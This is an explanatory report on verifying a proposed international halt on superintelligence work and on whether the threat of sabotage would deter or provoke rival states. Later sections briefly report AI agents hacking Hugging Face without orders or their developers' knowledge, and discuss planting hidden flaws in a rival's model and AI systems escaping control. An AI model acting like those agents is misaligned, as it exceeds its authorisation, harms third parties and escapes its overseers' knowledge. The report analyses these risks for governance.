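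Even very good records could miss enough chips to be dangerous. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If inspectors accounted for 99 percent of them, 150,000 would still be missing. Running together at 40 percent of peak speed, those chips would reach the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under five hours. Most of the missing chips would probably be scattered among owners with no plans to exceed the limit, but a government could collect some of them.

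Power and satellite data can currently reveal only large computing sites. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether investigators could find a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A thousand H100s draw about 700 kilowatts, less than many ordinary factories. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, they would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about a month.

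A state could also put a data centre underground or under water, so Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other checks. An underwater site might still be discovered, because few companies have experience building them and their employees could talk. Scher and colleagues doubt that any large secret government data centres exist yet. If they are right, a register of chips would be much easier to complete now than after governments start hiding chips.

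### Seeing what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can enter it, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. This requires no new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight published proposals for AI agreements. Seven use on-site inspectors, four use verification features on the chips, and four use separate monitoring devices.

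An inspector can easily confirm that a chip is switched off, but a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering a customer's question. Slowing the connections between chips, as the draft allows, could avoid this problem by making large-scale training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A group could run a model for customers but could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a training run. Engineers could probably build such groups with minor changes to existing equipment.

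This defence is promising against frontier-scale training but weaker against the draft's much lower limit. A single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven or eight months without any fast connection to the outside. The groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would need another way to tell what each group was doing.

**Security features on chips** offer the most direct view of what the chips are running. A chip could record the code and data it ran and sign that record cryptographically, so its owner could not alter it undetected. The owner would not have to show inspectors the model itself. Confidential Computing lets an agreed program examine encrypted information and report only the result, and Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic.

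Existing chips are probably not secure enough for a treaty. A government would control the building that houses them and might have years to attack the hardware. Far weaker attackers have succeeded, including a graduate student with a laptop who broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that ideal security mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and in November 2025 they knew of no significant progress since then.

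**Network taps** copy a sample of the data that passes between machines, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work without relying on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped hash of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. Inspectors would not need to keep a readable copy of the traffic, because they could later ask the owner to show that the declared work matches the hashes.

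But traffic at the edge of a data centre gives only limited information about activity inside it. To see everything, inspectors would have to tap the connections between individual chips, and Baker and colleagues say manufacturers would have to redesign some of the connecting equipment. Taps also can't reveal chips in buildings that inspectors don't know about.

**Power sensors** are simpler and could be fitted to existing machines. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software learned the patterns of current when the chip was idle or running a model, then flagged anything different. Without any examples of training to learn from, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.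 In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds.

The main advantage is that inspectors don't have to guess how a state will try to disguise its work. Kimpson describes two other tests from 2026 in which software learned from labelled examples of training. The software was 97 or 98 percent accurate under ordinary conditions, but it caught less than half the training under some unfamiliar disguises. A second check fixed most of this problem in one of the tests.

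Kimpson's result is impressive for a prototype, but it comes from one chip and a model with 168 million weights, far smaller than a frontier model. The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the software may fail to detect later training and give no warning. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adjusts their disguise after studying the detector.

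False alarms could also be a problem in large data centres. The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the rate held, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could reduce the number by looking for patterns across chips, since a large training run would use many of them.

**Re-running samples of declared work** tests whether a developer has reported it truthfully. The developer would hand over its code, data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen segments of the run. If 1 percent of the segments were misreported, checking 300 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), so inspectors could check a very long run without repeating most of it.

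Two runs of the same training code can give slightly different results, so inspectors would have to accept approximate matches. A skilled forger might then invent records that passed, and researchers are still looking for reliable tests to detect such forgeries. The two governments would also need a data centre that both trusted. The inspecting country would supply and secure the machines, while the country under inspection would control what information left the building.

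Re-running declared work cannot reveal undeclared work, so to find it inspectors would compare the declared computation with the power the chips used or the hours they ran. Baker and colleagues warn that such measurements are imprecise. Suppose inspectors at a data centre with 100,000 H100s can't account for 2 percent of the computation. That is equivalent to 2,000 chips, which would need about ten months to train GPT-4 but only two weeks to reach the draft's limit. Measurements this imprecise could therefore be good enough to enforce a high limit but not a low one.

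### Asking the people involved

Interviews and whistleblower programmes can uncover any kind of violation, and governments could start them almost immediately. Building a frontier model takes many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out data-centre staff and suppliers.

A project with more participants is harder to keep secret, because any one of them can expose it. If each of 300 participants independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting the project, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one did. With 30 participants, the chance would fall to 26 percent. A government could lower the chance further by choosing loyal people and watching them closely, so nobody knows how well whistleblowing would work against a determined state.

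Rewards might encourage whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Regular private meetings between employees and inspectors would also make it harder for an employer to suppress reports. But if AI systems take over more of the work, a secret project will need fewer people, and whistleblowing, the easiest method to introduce, will become less reliable.

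### How a limit wears out

Even if inspectors could see every chip, a fixed limit on computation would weaken each year as training methods improved. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 study, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would need 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹, after five years. At a sixfold yearly improvement, it would need 10²⁴ ÷ 6⁵, or about 1.3 × 10²⁰.

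The table shows what this would mean for someone with 16 H100s, the most an owner could keep undeclared. It assumes the chips run at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Years from now | FLOP needed at 3× a year | Time on 16 H100s | FLOP needed at 6× a year | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months | 1.7 × 10²³ | 10 months |
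| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10 weeks | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 8 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 8 days | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 6 hours |

The compute needed to train such a model would fall below 10²² FLOP in a little over four years at the slower rate, or about two and a half at the faster one. The draft requires no permission for training below that threshold.

The true rate at which training efficiency improves is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 came out 22 months after GPT-4 and beat its score with about a fifth of the training computation, which suggests that efficiency improves by a factor of roughly 2.4 a year. Part of that gain comes from R1's longer reasoning, and one pair of models is too little evidence to rule out a factor of six a year.

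Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At a threefold improvement a year, that is nearly two years of progress from one invention. If a similar jump happened during a halt, governments might have little warning that their limit had become too high.

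Scher and colleagues think 10²⁴ FLOP models are safe with current methods, but as methods improve, a dangerous model could eventually be trained within that limit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a superintelligence would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. It would come within the limit after about six years at the slower rate of improvement, or about four at the faster one, so a halt intended to last for decades would fail long before its planned end.

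Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to find ever smaller groups of chips. Baker and colleagues conclude that a fixed limit on computation or capability is probably not viable indefinitely. They think societies will eventually need defences against dangerous AI, and that verification can help by showing what the newest systems can do before those abilities spread. States that needed more time to prepare could restrict chip production and perhaps large experiments on AI methods. Scher and colleagues want a much longer delay, so they would restrict AI research itself.

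### Checking a ban on research

Research is harder to find than a data centre because it can take so little equipment. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. The draft would not require anyone to declare that many chips or report a training run of that size, and it would forbid the work only because of its purpose.

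Chip controls would still hinder some research. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and the benefits of several important methods depend on the scale of training. A secret group could collect promising ideas using a few chips, but it might need many more chips to learn which ideas would improve a frontier model.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify a research ban, though some need further development. Which are most useful depends on who might break the rules. The authorities would know who the former AI companies were, and those companies would mostly want to obey the law. The draft proposes auditors for them. An AI system could also read their code and report only possible violations, so that inspectors did not learn trade secrets. Inspectors could also test the companies' new models. If a permitted model were much better than its training could explain,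 somebody would probably have used a forbidden method.

These checks would not reveal a secret government laboratory. To find one, other countries would have to rely mainly on spies, defectors and interviews with people who had the necessary skills. A few academics working independently would be even harder to find, though Scher expects them to make slow progress unless they discover a new approach to AI.

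A ban could be worth having even if inspectors missed some violations. Most researchers want to keep their jobs and stay out of prison, and investors would avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold improvement that would otherwise take about four years would take more than 40. That could turn a short pause into the halt that MIRI wants.

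The calculation is probably too favourable, because the people who continued the research would choose the most promising ideas, and a tenth of the effort might produce more than a tenth of the progress. Scher also calls the estimate speculative. But a ban that only slowed research would still give inspectors years to notice that a limit was becoming too weak. However, an agreement with excellent checks on chips could fail because of research that those checks were unlikely to find.

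### Does "if implemented today" still hold?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that their plan would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today". *Verification for International AI Governance*, published four months earlier by Harack, Trager and colleagues, seems to contradict this. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

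Most of the disagreement is about how much intrusion governments would accept. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that the rules will have to cover secret military and intelligence work without exposing it. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the mechanisms they studied need years of research, but that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. The draft agreement requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors can't verify, so it can work with today's technology if governments will let foreign inspectors in and give up some of their computing power.

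How soon a promise could be verified therefore depends on what exactly a government promises:

| Promise | When others could verify it |
|---|---|
| The chips in a known data centre are off | Now, with inspectors on site |
| There is no undeclared site with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents | Probably now, using satellites and other intelligence |
| The chips in a known data centre do only permitted work | After several years of engineering, if the work must stay secret |
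| There is no undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Perhaps never with confidence |
| Nobody is doing forbidden research | Perhaps never with confidence |

In the year since Scher and colleagues made their claim, the world's capacity for running AI agents has grown several times over. The draft does little to limit how people use existing models. Users can get better answers from some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, by giving them more time to work. This requires no new training, so inspectors watching for large training runs would not detect it.

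Open-weight models have also improved. If they are as close behind the best closed models in AI research as they are in cyber skills, then by next summer an open-weight model will be able to do anything today's best closed models can do to speed up that research. The draft would limit further training of such a model, but its owner could still use it for forbidden research on a few undeclared chips.

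The greatest change may be the automation of AI research. Scher and colleagues thought monitoring would be manageable partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to superintelligence. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. Scher wants a halt, which gives him a reason to stress this trend, but Amodei also sees it, and AI companies are openly trying to automate their research.

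If AI research can be automated, any data centre that runs a capable model could also serve as a research laboratory. Inspectors would have to know what people were asking the model to do, as well as whether anyone was training a new one. AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how thorough that monitoring is. Detecting forbidden AI research would probably be harder, because it has so much in common with ordinary programming.

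Automating AI research could make some checks easier. AI systems do not have the rights that people have, so governments could record everything an automated researcher did with fewer legal objections. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and report anyone who asked for them. This might help in a data centre under inspection, but the owner of an open-weight model could remove that behaviour and run the model in private.

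The draft's limits on large training runs would probably be about as enforceable now as they were in November 2025, because such runs still need many chips. The rest of the plan is much less certain to be enough. To get the same level of safety today, governments might have to monitor how people use existing models or switch off many of the chips that run them. The draft is easier to accept because it lets people keep using the AI they already have, and either measure would weaken that advantage.

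## Would the threat of sabotage deter or provoke?

A government that relies on sabotage instead of a treaty has to learn the same things about its rival as an inspector would, but nobody lets it into the data centre. It then has to convince the rival that it would act on what it found. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would deter a bid for superintelligence only under these conditions:

- The government sees the project in time to stop it.
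- Both sides know roughly what would trigger an attack.
- An attack would stop the project, or delay it long enough to matter.
- The rival believes the attack would come.
- The rival is better off holding back than going ahead.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) works through a similar list, based on general deterrence theory, and finds MAIM weak on most points. David Abecassis, who wrote it, later helped draft MIRI's halt agreement, so he has a preferred alternative. But he agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states won't sit idle while a rival builds superintelligence.

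### How reliable sabotage has to be

Suppose, for illustration, that a finished project is worth 100 to the state that builds it, that being sabotaged costs it 50, and that holding back is worth 20. Let *d* be the chance that a rival detects the project and *s* the chance that it can stop a project it has detected. The chance of the project being stopped is then *q* = *d* × *s*, and going ahead is worth

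100 × (1 − *q*) − 50*q* = 100 − 150*q*

If *d* is 50 percent and *s* is 60 percent, *q* is 30 percent and going ahead is worth 55. That is more than 20, so deterrence fails. If both are 90 percent, *q* is 81 percent, going ahead is worth about −22, and deterrence holds. Deterrence requires a *q* above about 53 percent. A rival that detects only half of all projects therefore can't deter this state even if its attacks always work, because going ahead would still be worth 25.

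The tipping point moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Chance of stopping the project needed to deter |
|---|---|
| As above | 53% |
| Holding back is worth 40 | 40% |
| Holding back is worth 0 | 67% |
| The state can rebuild and try again, losing 50 each time | 62% |
| A finished project is worth 1,000 | 93% |
| Being sabotaged leaves the state no worse off than holding back | 100% |

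Some critics argue that the threat of sabotage won't deter leaders who expect superintelligence to bring permanent security or limitless wealth, because losing a few data centres would matter little by comparison. If the prize is infinite, no finite penalty would deter them unless sabotage was certain to work. Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because a first strike offers no prize that could make up for the retaliation. A partial answer is that the prize is infinite only for someone who ignores the risk of losing control of superintelligence. A leader who takes that risk seriously might not want to go ahead even without a threat.

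The bottom row of the table comes from an objection by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institution. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that the loss from stopping one's own AI development is "essentially the same" as the loss from an attack, since either way the programme is gone. If so, a state loses nothing by continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still slow a determined rival and steer it towards less risky methods. They could add that the two losses differ. MAIM would let a state that holds back keep its chatbots, its commercial data centres and its money, while an attack could destroy all three and start a wider conflict. But this argument holds only if the rival leaves ordinary AI alone.

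### Seeing the project in time

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, describes two mistakes a government could make. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or its spies might miss a new model design and let China win the race.

Arnold, a political scientist, expects both mistakes because the easiest things to watch, such as chips and data centres, are poor guides to progress. He points out that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek-R1 had surprised them. They were surprised even though DeepSeek publishes its models, and a secret military laboratory would give far less warning.

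Frontier work is also spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States by Arnold's count, and a breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence agency can confirm it. Monitoring is probably easier for China, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese companies have close ties to a state that watches its own people. Leading Chinese developers publish many of their models, which helps the Americans, but they could stop.

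A spy who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can usually steal the rival's methods too, and the rival can't tell which the spy came for. A reply posted under an article critical of MAIM accepts this and argues that stealing a model is itself a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That makes theft stabilising in one sense, but it also gives more people access to a dangerous model.

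Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney thinks MAIM could work only at this middle speed. If progress were much faster, a rival would notice too late, and if it were much slower, nobody would get far enough ahead to be worth attacking.

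A recursion would be hard to detect even with enough time, because it consists largely of AI models running, which looks from outside like any other busy data centre. Inspectors with access would still need several years of engineering before they could confirm what the chips are doing without exposing secret work. Spies might detect a recursion, because they can read messages and recruit employees, which inspectors mostly can't. But a government relying on spies alone should expect to be unsure when it has to decide whether to act.

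### Where the line is

Because companies are automating research gradually, a rival might never see a single step that seemed worth a war. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes what it wants in steps too small to fight over. A line drawn at dangerous abilities would also be hard to apply, because a model that is better at programming is also better at AI research, whatever its developers built it for. Developers often can't predict how good a model will be, and they can make it much more capable after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from second-hand information.

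MIRI also argues that using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections is circular. A state wants inspections because it can't monitor a red line, but it can't credibly threaten to attack when that line is crossed unless it can monitor it. The state could instead threaten something easier to identify, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI. MIRI says this appears to be unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist it as blackmail.

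Supporters reply that vague lines often work. Nobody has published exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Delaney argues that Russia would be more aggressive if it knew that no country would shoot. Hendrycks and Khoja note that laws constrain people even when they use vague words like "reasonable". If a rival misjudges where the line is, another state can warn it with a small cyberattack before anyone considers missiles.

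These comparisons leave out how much a state gains by approaching the line. A Russian pilot gains little from flying slightly further into NATO airspace, but an AI company gains customers, revenue and faster research from each extra task it automates. It therefore has a strong incentive to get as close to a recursion as its government will allow. If the line were vague, both countries would then spend most of their time near it.

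MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Satellites can already find the biggest data centres, and a rival would still be a long way from superintelligence when it crossed such a line. Yudkowsky proposed something similar in *Time* in 2023, writing that countries in a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The earlier line would make deterrence more reliable, but it would give up the main attraction of MAIM, which is that companies can keep building better models.

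### What past attacks achieved

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times, and the results give some idea of what sabotage can do.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had built for Iraq, before it started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it, but Saddam Hussein moved the nuclear effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium. By later Iraqi accounts, its staff grew from several hundred to about 7,000. Inspectors discovered the programme's true extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. French engineers and international inspectors had been watching Osirak, so it would have been hard to make a bomb there in secret. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi weapon or brought one closer.

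The Stuxnet worm, which American and Israeli agencies are widely believed to have built, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010 by making them spin until they broke. MIRI estimates that this was 11 percent of the centrifuges the worm could have hit. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program range from almost nothing to about two years. Iran replaced the centrifuges, had about twice as many installed by 2013, and built up its own cyber forces, which American prosecutors later blamed for attacks on American banks.

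In June 2025, Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed some of its nuclear scientists, and American bombers then hit three sites, including one under a mountain. American military intelligence estimated in a leaked early assessment that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and at an American base in Qatar, then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. In November 2025, the agency reported that for five months it had been unable to verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

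Not every target responds this way. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria neither retaliated nor, as far as anyone knows, built another. The record also leaves out governments that never started a weapons programme because they expected an attack. Still, Iraq and Iran both continued after being attacked, and both became harder to monitor. Neither had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China do, so anyone attacking an American or Chinese AI project would have to expect a much more dangerous reply than the missiles Iran fired at a base in Qatar.

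### Would it work on AI?

An AI project is in some ways harder to damage than a centrifuge plant. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and track its performance closely. If MIRI is right that they would probably notice interference before training ends, an attacker would destroy only the work done since the last good copy. Malicious code aimed at the chips would have to work on different hardware run by different companies, and the owners could switch off the power before it spread. In the war games MIRI describes, both countries sabotaged each other's projects and both kept advancing, but more slowly. War games are weak evidence because they reflect what their players believe, but Abecassis had not yet seen one in which sabotage halted AI development.

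Missiles would do more lasting damage, since a government can copy a model in minutes but has to wait for new chips. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. But Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the largest training runs depend on a few enormous sites that nobody could quickly replace or move underground. An attacker might therefore be able to stop a recursion that needs a huge fleet of AI researchers without hitting hundreds of targets, although a smaller fleet could carry on elsewhere.

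Delaney suggests a subtler method, in which China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might be afraid to put that model in charge of weapons. This would cost very little and kill nobody, and it would work best against the country most careful about what it deployed.

How much delay an attacker needs depends on what it fears. If the United States leads by seven to nine months, sabotage that delays it by six months would bring China nearly level, as long as China's own work continued. That might be enough for China to avoid American domination. But both countries would then be close to superintelligence at the same time, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that developers will drop their precautions. The sabotage may therefore make a misaligned superintelligence more likely. Preventing that too would require repeatedly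 stopping both countries' work until alignment was solved.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

An attack makes sense for the saboteur only if the harm it expects to prevent is greater than the retaliation it expects to suffer. Let *h* be the harm a rival's success would do, *c* the chance that the project really is a bid for superintelligence that would otherwise succeed, and *k* the expected cost of retaliation. With *s* again the chance that an attack works, the saboteur should attack if

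*c* × *s* × *h* > *k*

Suppose *h* is 200, *s* is 60 percent, and an attack has a 30 percent chance of starting a war that would do 300 in harm, so *k* is 90. A government certain about the project would expect an attack to prevent 120 in harm, which is more than *k*, so it would attack. It wouldn't attack if it were less than 75 percent certain.

The target can change this calculation by convincing the saboteur that war is likely. If the saboteur puts the chance of war at 60 percent, *k* rises to 180 and no amount of certainty justifies an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney see this as the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, so China might have to risk nuclear war to damage an American training run. The United States could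 strengthen the counterthreat by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines.

Supporters answer that a saboteur can start at the bottom of the escalation ladder instead of with an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to prepare such attacks. They also argue that sabotage would be self-defence, because the real aggressor is the state seeking total dominance. That argument could sway allies and public opinion, but it is less likely to sway the government whose data centre was sabotaged.

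The equation also shows why a more believable threat can be more dangerous. If the saboteur thinks a rival's superintelligence would do harm worth 2,000 instead of 200, it should attack even if it is only 7.5 percent sure the project is a real bid. Its threat would be believable, but at that threshold more than nine attacks in ten could hit something harmless. Deterrence as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it requires leaders frightened enough to make the threat credible, and leaders that frightened would also be quick to act on bad information. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues predicted such a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

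At present, the greater danger is that nobody would act. Mazarr reports that neither government seems to expect a sudden, decisive moment, and that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of technologists' hype about AI and deterrence. Officials may change their minds, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but deterrence has to work before the project succeeds. A government that became frightened only at the end would have no time to make its threat understood.

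Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will attack hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25 percent, which would be worth planning for but is far from "assured". These numbers are one analyst's guesses, and he says others disagree on many particulars.

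### Is it safe to hold back?

A threat deters only if the other side can avoid the punishment by complying. Under MAIM, a state that complies might be attacked anyway because its rival misread a satellite photograph. Suppose a state that holds back has a 20 percent chance of being attacked by mistake. In the earlier example, holding back would be worth 6 instead of 20 (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50), and to deter a bid, the rival would need a 63 percent chance of stopping it, up from 53 percent. Each false alarm would make restraint look less attractive to every state watching.

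Arnold describes how the threat of sabotage could provoke an attack. Each government thinks its rival will attack if it believes the government is close to superintelligence, so each sees a reason to attack first. Each also knows that the other is thinking the same way. This could happen even if neither government wants superintelligence, as long as each believes the other suspects it of trying to build it.

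Mazarr would address the danger by reversing MAIM. He wants the United States and China to promise *not* to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and defend their own. He argues that nuclear peace rested on both sides being able to survive a first strike and hit back, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States build an AI industry that can withstand attack, along with the means to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to slow progress.

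This is almost the opposite of Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to leave large data centres exposed. Which advice is better depends heavily on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country ever gains an absolute advantage. A state could then tolerate its rival's continued progress, and protecting projects well would reduce the temptation to strike. But if progress comes suddenly, protection could let one country finish a recursion without the other being able to stop it.

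Mutual protection also does much less to prevent misalignment. A system that escaped from either state's control would still endanger both, even if they had promised to leave each other's projects alone. Mazarr includes alignment and control in his resilience programme, but leaves each country to carry it out at home.

### When the hackers are AI agents

AI has recently become good enough at hacking to affect the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. In the joint British and American test, the best American models completed most of a simulated attack on a corporate network. A government with such models could look for weaknesses in many data centres at once, with far fewer skilled people than Stuxnet must have needed. This may make cyber sabotage cheaper and more reliable, which would help MAIM.

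But the abilities are not evenly shared. The country ahead in AI also has the best automated hackers, and can use them to find and repair its own weaknesses first. The country behind has more reason to sabotage but worse tools. If the leader's models kept improving during a recursion, its defences might improve faster than anyone else's attacks, and the threat would stop being mutual just when it was needed. A weaker attacker could still get through, though, because defenders have to protect everything, including old software and tired employees.

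AI agents also make it harder to know who is attacking. Wildeford and Delaney point out that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. It could also attack without any government's orders, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into Hugging Face. If those agents had attacked a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have seen hundreds of them working together from an American company's computers. Washington could not have warned anyone, because OpenAI's researchers did not know what was happening. Chinese officials would have had good reason to suspect American sabotage, since rivals are supposed to expect sabotage under MAIM.

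Conversely, a state that had sabotaged a rival could blame runaway agents, and after July the excuse would sound plausible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible proved key to shaping the international response.

Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that the risk of sabotage can deter a bid for superintelligence even if nobody could identify the saboteur. But after an attack, the victim has to decide whether to retaliate and against whom, and an innocent rival would be eager to clear its name. The channel for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up could help, but only if the company responsible has noticed that its agents are operating outside its control.

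### What inspections would add

In the original example, a 50 percent chance of detection and a 60 percent chance of successful sabotage failed to deter the state. If the rival government spends heavily on better attacks and raises its success rate to 90 percent, going ahead is still worth 32.5, well above the 20 for holding back. If it instead raises detection to 90 percent and keeps its sabotage success rate at 60 percent, going ahead is worth 19, and the state narrowly prefers to hold back. This result depends on the starting numbers, but detection is also the weaker half of MAIM in practice. Inspections would also reduce mistaken attacks and give a state that was holding back some way to prove it.

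Both camps come close to agreeing that stable deterrence would need verification. Hendrycks and Khoja say that more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. Delaney doubts that MAIM will arise at all, but thinks that if it did, its survival over years or decades would depend on verification, because each side would otherwise be tempted to break out first. They differ more over how to achieve it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fear of sabotage to push governments to negotiate. Pressure does sometimes work. Sanctions and the threat of force helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, though an actual attack in 2025 had the opposite effect.

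MAIM probably can't work on its own for long. The threat might delay a large, conspicuous project, and it could back up an agreement if one side cheated. But without inspectors, each government would have to guess at work it couldn't see and would have little reassurance when the other was holding back. If Washington and Beijing want inspections, they would do better to negotiate them before anyone attacks, since Iran shut inspectors out after it was attacked.

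## What the record of arms control shows

Rival powers have occasionally admitted each other's inspectors, or limited weapons they valued without inspections, but both are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals don't avoid the great expense of an arms race by agreeing on its likely outcome. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because an honest state could let inspectors go wherever they liked.

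### What else inspectors see

Inspectors who can go wherever they like learn whether a state is cheating, but they may also learn how to attack a base or how weak the army is. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to detect cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

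Suppose, for illustration, that a state would gain 60 by cheating undetected and lose 40 if caught. It will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 60 percent. Suppose also that the deal is worth 40 to its rival, and each percentage point of detection reveals military secrets worth 0.5 to the rival. The rival will keep the deal while it is worth more than the secrets, which is true below 80 percent, so a detection chance between 60 and 80 percent suits both. If the secrets are worth 1 per point, the rival will break the deal above 40 percent. The state complies only at 60 percent or more, so no level of inspection works.

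Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid weapons work and guarded his life. The United States was backing plots to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If China refused to open a data centre to inspectors, that would likewise be weak evidence that it was cheating.

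### Where AI fits

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the trade-off worst. They sort 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Wide use matters because an inspector who checks one thing then sees many others.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
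| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyberweapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970: the "dead zone" |

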